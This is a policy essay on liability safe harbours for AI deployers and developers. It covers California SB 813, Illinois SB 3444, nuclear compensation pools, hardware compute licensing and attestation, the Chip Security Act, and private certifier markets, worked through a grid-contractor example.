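According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), McNerney accepted an amendment in July about the use of audits in court. The final act kept the amendment but dropped the commission. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating verifiers, but nobody has to hire one. The act creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard, and an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

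The contractor would therefore get evidence rather than a liability shield. The clause covers the use of AI as well as its development, so it reaches deployers whom the presumption had left out, but it doesn't change the burden of proof. Victims could presumably use an unfavourable audit as evidence too. If a favourable audit lowered their chance of winning from 50% to 45%, it would save a contractor outside the compute regime $400,000 in expected damages. The contractor would pay up to that much for the audit, and joining a compute regime would become slightly less attractive.

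The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. If many companies hire verifiers, that will be evidence against the claim that voluntary oversight needs a liability shield, although an audit burdens a company much less than a regime in which residents can switch off the product.

### Illinois and a shield for the largest harms

Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444, introduced in Illinois in February 2026, offered developers more protection and required less of them in return. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. A developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it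 until the model's release, and had published a transparency report with the model.

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that occurred without meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

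The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds and risk-reduction measures, but the developer chose all of these itself. It also had to explain whether and how the developer would use outside assessors, so a developer could comply by saying that it would use none. The condition about following the protocol applied only before release, so a developer that later abandoned its monitoring could have kept its protection unless a court found its conduct reckless. A developer could also have skipped the publications if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

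The bill's shield had the opposite effect on incentives from a cap. A developer whose model caused $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, but would owe nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion and met the bill's other tests. Under a cap, a developer pays something for every accident, whereas this shield removed liability for the harms that developers most need to prevent. Chandra and colleagues instead exclude catastrophic harm from their safe harbour.

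SB 3444's computing threshold would also have given developers just below it a reason to spend more on computing, because crossing it brought protection. A developer that had spent $95 million would have had a reason to spend another $6 million to qualify. Crossing a threshold in Europe or California instead brings duties, so a developer near the line has a reason to use less computing or report less of it.

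None of this would have helped the grid contractor, which had not trained a frontier model. The developer's safe harbour would have increased the contractor's exposure, because victims of a catastrophic blackout that met the bill's definition could no longer have sued the developer and could have made the contractor their main target. If the contractor had only $400 million, the victims would have borne most of the loss.

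The bill divided AI companies as well as lawyers. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), OpenAI defended the approach as a way to reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill because it wanted developers to remain accountable, and backed a rival bill that required public safety plans and incident reports. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped legislators draft stricter liability bills, said the bill offered near-total protection for meeting very weak requirements. Anat Lior of Drexel University noted that the law on highly dangerous activities usually ignores the defendant's state of mind, and thought intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved.

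OpenAI changed its position within weeks. It told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records no committee vote on the bill and shows that the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation-tracking service, lists no later action.

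Illinois then enacted a different law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The act requires large developers to undergo yearly outside audits, give the auditors the materials they need and publish summaries of the findings, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the act. Because it is mandatory, legislators obtained stronger oversight than SB 3444 asked for without having to offer a liability shield in return.

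### Paying victims from a common fund

A liability cap can be combined with a compensation pool so that victims don't bear the whole shortfall. The American nuclear industry has used this arrangement since the 1970s. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor and companies were reluctant to build plants without a limit on their liability. The government at first promised up to $500 million more from public funds. Congress later made the industry responsible for providing the additional money.

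The operator of a large reactor now has to buy $500 million of private insurance for its site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has promised only to consider further help for victims. For the most serious accidents, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

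The fund helped the cap survive a constitutional challenge. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted the arrangement as a fair substitute for ordinary lawsuits, partly because victims gained an assured source of money. Without the Act, they might have won a larger judgment against a company that couldn't pay it. Defenders of a compute regime that capped damages without guaranteeing compensation couldn't make this argument.

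The $16 billion may still be too little. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the Japanese government estimated compensation alone at about 7.9 trillion yen, or roughly $70 billion at the time. The American pool is also untested. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, well within the first layer.

A pool would spread the cost of the grid contractor's accidents across members without removing it. Suppose the regime has 20 members with identical agents and $50 million bonds. After a $400 million accident, each member would pay $17.5 million to cover the $350 million beyond the bond. These payments would average $3.15 million per member per period, reducing each member's payoff from $7.55 million to $4.4 million, and all 20 would leave.

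A partial pool could work. Members would stay if the pool paid up to about $170 million per accident. Together with the bond, this would give victims about $220 million, more than twice what the largest bond the contractor would accept could provide. Members can afford this because they keep their money until an accident happens, instead of paying to lock it up in advance.

That saving depends on members paying when payment is due. American reactor owners have to show regulators every year that they could meet their share, and they can't easily abandon a reactor. A contractor could leave a voluntary compute regime, or close the subsidiary that had joined, so its promise to pay would need backing from a bank guarantee or something similar. A pool with equal contributions would also overcharge the safest members, who would be the first to leave.

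The pool gives the contractor little incentive to take care. The $1 million precaution would save the contractor less than $40,000 of its own pool contributions. The other 19 members would together save more than $700,000, so they would have a reason to inspect the contractor and insist on the precaution. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, though fear of stricter regulation probably mattered more to them than shared premiums.

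### Excluding recklessness and gross negligence

Most safe harbours withhold protection from the worst conduct, so their effect depends heavily on where legislators draw the line. Suppose the contractor's building records are out of date. If nobody thought to check them, that may be ordinary negligence. If the agent had already disconnected three occupied buildings and still nobody checked, a court might call it gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care. If a manager understood the danger and kept the agent running to avoid a delay, that would be reckless. A person would have acted intentionally only if they wanted the clinic to lose power or knew that it would.

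The original SB 813 would have protected the contractor in all but the last case. SB 3444 also excluded recklessness but not gross negligence. The payoff formula of Chandra and colleagues has no term for fault, so a contractor that stays inside its envelope loses the same bond whether it was careful or reckless.

An exclusion for recklessness has a weakness similar to the one the California senators identified. Recklessness usually requires that the company knew of the risk, or of facts that made it obvious, so a company can protect itself by not looking for risks. Gross negligence doesn't require that knowledge, so under an exclusion for gross negligence, a contractor could lose its cap for never reviewing its agent's past mistakes.

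Courts applied such an exclusion after New York's 1977 blackout. Consolidated Edison's terms of service protected it from claims for ordinary negligence, but not gross negligence. Food Pageant, a grocery chain, sued the utility for the cost of spoiled food and lost business, and persuaded a jury that it had been grossly negligent. Among other failings, the control-room operator had not disconnected enough customers in time to save the rest of the system. The state's highest court upheld the verdict in 1981.

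Excluding gross negligence from the protection would cost the contractor relatively little. If one accident in four involves gross negligence and victims can prove it half the time, the contractor would expect to pay about $390,000 more per period and would still earn about $7.16 million by joining. The extra money would go to victims, and the contractor could avoid most of the cost by managing its agent properly.

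The larger drawback may be legal uncertainty. If an accident causes $400 million in harm and the cap prevents victims from recovering $350 million of it, their lawyers will allege gross negligence to get the cap lifted. The contractor would then have to defend its conduct at trial even if it had met every condition. Legislators could limit these disputes by listing acts that automatically remove the cap, such as ignoring a written warning about a specific danger or disabling the agent's logs. Those acts are easier to prove than a general failure of care, but the list would again miss whatever legislators had not foreseen.

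## Setting conditions that can be verified

A list of acts that remove the liability cap is useful only if someone can find out, perhaps a year after an outage, what the contractor and its agent did. Chandra and colleagues want chips to supply part of that evidence, and their cap covers only conduct that attestation can confirm stayed inside the envelope. Evidence from the hardware could resolve some questions in a liability claim almost automatically, but not whether the contractor was careful or whether the agent hurt anyone.

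### Inside a computing licence

Besides the model, budget and dates, the licence that Chandra and colleagues describe contains a policy, which could list the tools the agent may use. Suppose the grid contractor's licence allows 2 billion tokens over a year. (A token is a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes.) The licence would work like this:

1. The signing authority identifies the model by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its weights. If the contractor changes even one weight, the fingerprint no longer matches.
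2. The authority sets the budget in a unit that the system can meter: operations, tokens, running time or tool calls, which are the agent's commands to other software.
3. The chip checks the signature and the dates without a network connection, so it needs a clock that the contractor can't turn back.
4. The chip subtracts the agent's work from the remaining budget. It does this locally, so the agent never has to wait for a distant server before acting.
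5. A separate ceiling in the hardware limits what any licence can release. If the authority signed a licence for 20 billion tokens by mistake and the certified ceiling were 3 billion, the chip would stop at 3 billion.
6. The chip halts when the budget or the time runs out.

Each step creates work for whoever drafts the rules. A contractor that retrains its model to fix a fault is outside the envelope until it gets a new licence, so a slow signing authority could keep a model with a known fault in service. The token budget also has to apply to the total used across all the agent's chips. If the agent runs on 24 chips and each one accepts the full licence, it could use 48 billion tokens instead of 2 billion. To prevent this, the authority would have to give each chip about 83 million tokens, or the chips would need a secure way to keep a joint count.

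An automatic halt can cause problems for a power grid. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal in which chips without a valid licence drop to 1% of their normal performance. An agent that usually responded to an overloaded power line in one second would then take 100 seconds. The licence should therefore require the contractor to hand control to its staff before the budget runs out, and the statute should state who pays if the halt causes an outage.

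### Facts and harm findings

Chandra and colleagues distinguish what hardware can attest from what people have to judge. Besides identifying the model and the amount of computing, attestation could show whether the agent stayed inside a closed software environment and called only permitted tools. People would still have to judge whether the result was harmful, because the chip's record of a power cut, for example, would be the same whether the affected block held empty offices or a clinic.

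The record also doesn't cover chips outside the regime. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expect that future chips could prove that nobody had ever trained a model above a given size on a particular set of devices. Even then, the contractor could run a second agent on ordinary chips and have it send commands to the same switches. The city could prevent this by having the switches accept only commands signed by a licensed chip.

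Chandra and colleagues propose judging harm through a process closer to a court's. Someone claims that the agent caused harm, others have a set period to challenge the claim, and appeals go to a slower and more trusted body.

Their definition leaves open who may bring a claim, how long the period lasts and how strong the evidence must be, and those details will decide many cases. A 30-day limit would be long enough for spoiled medicines but not for an injury that doctors trace to the outage a year later. A claimant must also show that the outage caused a particular person's loss, which can be hard even when nobody disputes that the outage happened.

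Permission to run the agent doesn't depend on deciding whether it caused harm. A regime with no trusted way to decide this could therefore still start and stop agents, but it couldn't run a liability bond.

### An injury inside the budget

Suppose the agent cuts power to the clinic's block, and a courier falls on the dark stairs and breaks her hip. Her losses come to $600,000. The signed records show that the agent ran the licensed model under a current licence, used 1.1 billion of its 2 billion tokens, and used no forbidden tools.

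Under Chandra and colleagues' terms, the contractor owes nothing beyond its bond, and the courier would share in the bond only if she had paid to oppose the agent. But a finding of harm would still cost the contractor all $50 million.

The contractor would therefore gladly pay her $5 million to drop the claim. She would be much better off, but residents would have no finding of harm to consider when they next decided whether to support the agent. A bond that paid only the proven loss, up to $50 million, would remove most of this temptation.

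The same records could defeat her claim under an affirmative defence, but under a presumption of reasonable care she could still win by pointing to the contractor's out-of-date building records.

Whoever relies on an exception to liability normally has to prove that it applies, which suits this case because the contractor holds the records. The contractor would produce the licence and a continuous series of signed totals for the period, and the courier could then dispute whether they were genuine or complete. She would still have to prove that the outage caused her fall and, in a negligence claim, that the contractor was careless. To do that, she would need the agent's logs, which record what it read before it chose the block. The chip's totals won't contain that information, so legislators could require the contractor to disclose the logs as a condition of the protection.

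### When the record is missing

If the totals for the day of the accident are missing, attestation can't confirm that the agent stayed inside the envelope, so the cap clearly doesn't apply under Chandra and colleagues' wording.

Ordinary court rules on lost records are more lenient. If a party to an American federal lawsuit carelessly loses electronic records it should have kept, the judge may take only the steps needed to repair the harm to the other side. The judge may tell jurors to assume the records were unfavorable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. This rule doesn't cover records that nobody made, so a contractor could benefit from keeping few records under a statute with no provision for missing ones.

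The strict answer would cost an honest contractor little. In the base example, the agent has a 0.9% chance of causing $400 million of harm after allowing for refusal. If records went missing after one accident in 20, and the contractor then had a 50% chance of owing the $350 million above its bond, its expected cost would rise by about $79,000 per period. It would still earn about $7.47 million by joining, compared with $6 million if it stayed out.

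Leaving the cap in place when records are missing would be dangerous, because a contractor that had broken its licence could save an expected $175 million by losing its records.

Some gaps in the signed records won't be the contractor's fault. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a chip that detects interference wipes the secret key it uses to sign records, so a false alarm would leave later work unsigned. Drafters could let the contractor rely on other evidence in these cases, such as daily copies of the signed totals that an outside body already held, as long as the contractor reported the fault before any accident.

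### Why a computing budget is a poor measure of care

A computing budget limits how much computing a contractor can do, but it doesn't ensure that the contractor does it carefully, just as a fuel limit doesn't make a lorry driver careful. If the decision to disconnect the clinic took 4,000 tokens, it used 0.0002% of the contractor's annual allowance, so no practical budget could have prevented it.

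A token budget can discourage careful checking. Suppose the agent uses 20,000 tokens per decision when it first checks occupancy records and recent meter readings. The licence then covers 100,000 decisions a year instead of 500,000. If the grid needs 300,000 a year, the agent uses up its budget after four months, and the contractor has to ask for a larger one or drop the checks.

Training compute is also an imperfect measure of a model's capability. Ansari lists four known ways for a developer to get a stronger model while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger one, enlarging a model after its initial training, and letting it use more compute when it answers. A threshold that misses some capable models will also miss some dangerous ones, and it was never meant to detect whether a city was careless in connecting a model to its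 switches.

The budget limits activity, so the conditions have to specify care separately. Hardware can help with a few of these conditions. The licence could exclude the switches that serve hospitals, or require an employee's signature before each disconnection. The signature would prove that someone approved the command, but not that they had read it. An auditor would have to check whether the building records were up to date.

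### An American rule that presumes the worst

The US Commerce Department already accepts attestation as a way to rebut a legal presumption, though for export licences rather than damages. In January 2025 it issued a due-diligence rule for foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Reports had shown that silicon TSMC made for another customer ended up in a Huawei AI processor. A foundry sees the design it manufactures but may not know what a packaging company will later combine the silicon with or who will use the result.

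The rule therefore presumes that any logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometre or more advanced technology is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways. A designer that the department has approved or authorised can attest that the chip is not restricted. An approved packaging company can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirm the transistor count.

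A compute regime could copy this structure by presuming that a run fell outside the envelope until an approved body attested otherwise. Missing records would then need no special rule, because the presumption would stand. The foundry rule also shows the drawback of relying on something easy to count. A transistor count is weak evidence of what a buyer will do with a chip, and designers have a reason to stay just below the limit. The department planned for some of this by setting higher limits from 2027 for chips without the fast memory that AI work needs. A computing budget would need similar revisions as models became more efficient.

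The foundry rule took effect in January 2025. That May, the department announced that it was abandoning a separate rule on the worldwide distribution of AI chips, but it left this one in place. The department had issued the foundry rule as an interim rule, so anyone borrowing its wording would need to check for later amendments.

### What exists in December 2026

Most of the hardware for a full computing licence isn't ready. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and rated each by the most advanced version that anyone had publicly documented. The ratings that matter most for the grid contractor are these:

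| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What it could do for the contractor's regime |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Deployable now | Show how many chip-hours the contractor used |
| Suspension of a cloud account | Deployable now | Stop the agent |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Confirm which chips are in the building |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Show roughly where a chip is |
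| Attestation of the workload | Needs research and development | Show which model ran |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research and development | Show that the agent stayed within budget |
| Chips that stop without a licence | Needs research and development | Enforce the budget and end date |
| Joint control of approvals by several parties | Speculative | Stop one party from authorising a run alone |

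In offline licensing, a chip checks its licence without contacting anyone. A similar commercial system, Intel On Demand, unlocks processor features that a customer has paid for. No similar system enforces a public authority's limits on AI chips. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware highly speculative.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a more ambitious design. Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor could sign claims about the chip's work and block work that broke rules set by the chip's owner or a government. It could also stop the chip if nobody had installed a required update, which might be due every three months. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but warn that early ones may offer weaker security and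 simpler rules.

Companies can already buy chips with a narrower kind of attestation. NVIDIA offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence that confirms, daily or on demand, that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, the software built into the device. It supports attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips. Intel documents a service that can check up to eight chips in one request, so the contractor's 24 chips would need three requests. The checks NVIDIA describes don't identify which model ran or count its tokens.

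A regime that started now could still get much of what it needs from a cloud provider. The provider would count chip-hours, suspend the account when the allowance ran out and keep the records, while an auditor compared the installed model's fingerprint with the licence. The contractor would have to trust the provider's count, and the arrangement wouldn't cover chips the contractor owned. Ansari argues that security should match the likely opponent, and that hardware that shows evidence of tampering is a more realistic goal than tamper-proof hardware. A contractor that wants to keep its cap is easier to guard against than a hostile state.

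### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification has advanced faster because the American government wants to stop chip smuggling. In the usual method, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away, because light covers only 300 kilometres in that time and the signal has to travel both ways. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

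NVIDIA's software also uses timing measurements, according to Tom's Hardware, and is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the precision is about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify a country but not a building. The tool can't switch chips off remotely, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*, so it can't enforce a licence.

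The software was optional for customers when NVIDIA announced it in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips at the time.

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement by directing the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying that advanced chips sent abroad haven't gone to prohibited destinations. The options in the bill include inspections, company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster,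 a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version didn't require companies to build in tracking technology or remote shutdown, and let the department waive some rules. The committee's text also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the main requirement. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill mentions only "periodic" inspections, which could give a smuggler time to move the evidence.

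The act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott had agreed the day before to include it in the annual defence bill, but Congress still had to pass that bill. Even if it passes, the act covers chips that leave the United States, so it would give an American city's contractor no evidence about its own agent. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it or for what.

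### Keys, confidentiality and cost

A valid signature proves only that someone used the right key. If an official signs a licence by mistake, a contractor that relied on it in good faith should keep its protection, because it has no way to check the official's work. The contractor should lose that protection if it got the signature by giving false information.

Dividing the key among several holders makes misuse harder but can delay renewals. Suppose each of five holders has an independent 95% chance of responding on time. The chance that the renewal arrives on time is only 77% if all five must sign, but more than 99.8% if any three are enough. For large training runs, Ansari found no working prototype of shared approval and no settled answer to what should happen when a holder doesn't respond. The contractor's licence would need a rule for this, since a late renewal could switch off a grid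 agent that residents had voted to keep.

Verification also exposes information. Token counts reveal how much business a contractor does, and a record of switching commands could help a saboteur. The design by Petrie and colleagues could prove that the agent used less than 2 billion tokens without revealing that it used 1.1 billion. That proof would be enough for a regulator checking the budget, but the courier needs to know why the agent chose her block. An outside body could hold the detailed logs encrypted and release them only when someone brought a harm claim.

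O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify a broader risk in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which is that governments could use such hardware for surveillance. Like Sastry and colleagues, they consider oversight less feasible for small users, such as the grid contractor.

Slower chips would cost the contractor little. If it rents 24 chips at $3 an hour each, a year's computing costs about $630,000. A guarantee processor that slowed the chips by 10% would add roughly $70,000, compared with the $1.55 million the contractor gains by joining. Engineers, auditors and legal advice could easily cost more than that gain, and a company with one small agent would pay many of the same fixed costs as a company with fifty.

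The time needed to develop and deploy metering hardware is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the chips into use. If that work had begun in April 2026, the hardware would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Nobody could yet qualify for the safe harbour if a legislature made these chips a condition of it today.

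## Deciding who sets and runs the regime

Until metering chips are widespread, a safe harbour has to rely mostly on people. Somebody must write the conditions, inspect the contractor's records and decide when it has lost its protection. Legislators can give this work to four kinds of body:

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Why a deployer would join | Who can withdraw protection | How it tends to fail |
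|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's mandate | Legislators and a public agency | The law requires it | The agency, subject to appeal | Deployers evade it, or the agency lacks money and expertise |
| Private certifiers licensed by the state | The certifiers, within goals set by the state | Protection from lawsuits, or a legal duty to hire a certifier | The certifier, or the state by closing the certifier down | Certifiers win clients by being lenient |
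| Industry code | Companies or their trade association | Reputation, or fear of a stricter law | The association, by expelling a member | Companies sign and change little |
| Community adoption | The people who use the agent | They want to control it | The members, by vote | Few members vote, or outsiders suffer the harm |

### What a safe harbour does under a mandate

Chandra and colleagues compare a mandate to an environmental permit for a factory, or to the independent board that monitors safety during a clinical trial. Under the mandate, a regulator would let certain high-impact agents run only with the approval of the people they affect, and an independent body would organise the vote. The grid contractor would have to join with or without the liability cap, but the cap could still affect whether the contractor obeyed the law and whether legislators could pass it.

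On the base figures, the contractor would expect to earn $6 million by secretly running its agent on ordinary chips, $7.2 million by obeying with ordinary liability, and $7.55 million by obeying with the $50 million bond and cap. The cap therefore adds $350,000 to the reward for obeying.

The result reverses if victims have only a 10% chance of making the contractor pay. The contractor would then earn $9.2 million by secretly evading the mandate, compared with $8.64 million if it obeyed under ordinary liability and $7.55 million if it obeyed with the bond. The bond reduces its earnings because it forfeits the bond after every proven harm, whereas a court would rarely make it pay. With a $20 million fine for evasion, the regulator would need to catch about 3% of evaders to make the contractor obey without the bond, but more than 8% with it. Where liability is weak, adding this kind of safe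 harbour to a mandate would encourage evasion.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions without an attractive legal alternative push AI use into places where nobody can audit it. It cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

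The contractor is more like the office workers, who probably broke the rules for convenience, than the smugglers, who supplied buyers that couldn't get the chips legally. The legal options Gomes describes include subsidised access to monitored cloud computing. A subsidy would make compliance cheaper for every contractor, whereas a liability cap helps only those that expect to be sued.

A cap may also make a mandate easier to pass by reducing industry opposition. But a mandate can pass without one, as Illinois's audit law shows, and a cap can create opposition of its own, as the shield in California's SB 813 did.

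### Ball's voluntary certifiers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, wants private bodies to do most of the regulating. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813. His proposal would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
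2. Each certifier publishes safety and security standards. Developers can choose to join, and the certifier audits those that do once a year.
3. A certified developer owes no damages when someone else misuses its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The certifier can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks the standards.
5. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent certifier, and every developer it certified then loses its protection.

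Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. A fraudster's victims can't sue the phone company, and he thinks a developer should have similar protection when customers misuse a general-purpose model. He also considers lawsuits wasteful, citing estimates that about half of the money awarded in injury cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. His proposal includes no such compensation programme. Victims could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may have no money.

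The proposal would not help the contractor, because nobody had misused the model when the agent disconnected the clinic. It is also meant for companies that develop frontier software, and Ball thinks existing law deals reasonably well with physical systems such as self-driving cars and drones. Like the shield in Illinois's SB 3444, Ball's shield could even leave the contractor worse off. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack the grid, the victims might sue the contractor instead of the developer.

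Ball accepts that legislators could limit the full shield to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million in property damage, and offer only a presumption of reasonable care above that. He expects that offering only the presumption at every level of damage might lead some companies to stay out.

Ball opposes using computing hardware to govern AI within the United States. He thinks a chip that checked for malicious use would be at least a security hole required by the government, and at worst a way to watch all AI computing. He points to Chinese hackers who entered American phone networks partly through wiretapping systems that the law required. This is a serious objection to chips that inspect a customer's work, but a weaker one to chips that only count tokens and check an expiry date. Ball does support one bargain over computing, in which the government grants faster permits to data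 centres that meet strict cybersecurity requirements. Faster permits would be an incentive even if nobody could sue the data centre.

### Hadfield and Clark's compulsory market

Ball took much of his design from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He changed a central feature, their requirement that companies hire a private regulator. Their scheme doesn't need a liability shield to persuade companies to join, because a company that didn't hire a regulator would break the law.

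In their scheme, the government decides what regulation must achieve, and private regulators compete to find the cheapest way of achieving it. For the grid agent, a state could set a maximum rate of wrongful disconnections. One licensed regulator might send inspectors to check the contractor's building records, while another might sell software that reviews each disconnection before the switch opens. The contractor could choose either regulator and switch later. The state would audit both regulators, and could suspend or revoke a regulator's licence if its clients missed the target.

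Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and agencies struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough, and that industry bodies can write those requirements but aren't accountable to voters for decisions about matters such as discrimination. A market with public goals would instead keep those decisions with the government while attracting private money and engineers to the technical work.

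Hadfield and Clark's own account of China suggests that governments can sometimes write detailed rules quickly. A Chinese standard requires a developer to test its model with at least 500 questions it should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Hadfield and Clark note that the effect of these standards on the quality and cost of AI systems is still unknown.

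Measuring results is also harder when accidents are rare. Suppose a private regulator has 20 clients like the contractor. If each client's agent has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the state can expect one accident every five years. If the regulator is careless and the chance is 2%, it can expect one every two and a half years. It could take decades to distinguish a careful regulator from a careless one by serious accidents alone, so the state would need to count smaller failures, such as brief disconnections of the wrong building.

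Hadfield and Clark suggest another approach for the risk that someone uses AI to make biological weapons, where waiting for an accident would be unacceptable. A panel of experts would judge whether each private testing company's methods justified high confidence that a model was safe from such misuse. This approach relies more on expert opinion and less on measured results.

Congress is considering whether to make outside review compulsory. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would require companies that train the largest models to submit to review by independent verification organisations, publish information about their models, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents. Companies that only use other companies' AI tools, as the contractor does, would have the lightest duties. The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and in mid-September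 was still waiting for a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, which its supporters hoped to get in November.

Developers might get a single set of rules in return, instead of liability relief. The wider package of bills would override state laws on how companies build AI models. This override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Representative Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law. A developer might value uniform rules more than protection from lawsuits it doesn't expect to lose. The contractor would gain little, because states could still regulate how people use AI.

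### Whether competing certifiers would lower their standards

A company that chooses and pays its own certifier has a reason to prefer a lenient one. California's Senate Judiciary Committee raised this objection to SB 813, and Hadfield and Clark also take it seriously. They cite the credit rating agencies, whose failures contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The law shielded the agencies from liability for mistaken ratings, and no government body formally oversaw them. Hadfield and Clark also cite the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which followed years of underfunded federal oversight and heavy reliance on Boeing to certify its own systems.

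Hadfield and Clark reply that both failures resulted from weak supervision, which a government can correct. An agency would find it easier to watch five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. Competing regulators would also have a reason to expose one another's cheating. They admit that none of this helps if politicians don't want to regulate the industry or won't pay for the supervision.

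Having few certifiers makes each one easier to watch but harder to punish. If a state closed one of five certifiers, about a fifth of the industry would need a new one at once. The same problem arose in accounting, where only four large auditors remained after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. In 2005 American prosecutors settled a tax-shelter case against one of them, KPMG, without convicting the firm, partly because they feared losing another auditor.

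Under Ball's proposal, a certifier's clients all lose protection if the commission closes it, which gives them a reason to avoid lax certifiers. He calls closure a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. The contractor's figures suggest the threat of closure might be too weak.

Suppose a strict certifier would make the contractor hire the staff who approve every disconnection, and a lenient one would not. The contractor would earn $775,000 more per period with the lenient certifier. If that certifier has 19 other clients with similar agents, there is about a 16% chance that at least one of them causes a serious accident. If the commission then had a 50% chance of closing the certifier, the contractor would have about an 8% chance of losing its protection because of another client's accident. Joining is worth at most $1.55 million per period to the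 contractor, so this risk costs it at most about $120,000. That is less than the $775,000 it would gain, so it would choose the lenient certifier.

The answer changes if closure also removes protection for accidents that have already happened, which Ball doesn't specify. The contractor could then lose its cap after its own accident. This risk would add about $790,000 to the expected cost of choosing the lenient certifier, making the strict one slightly more attractive. But a company that had relied on its certificate in good faith could owe hundreds of millions of dollars because of the certifier's failings, which it had no way to discover.

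### Paying certifiers to be careful

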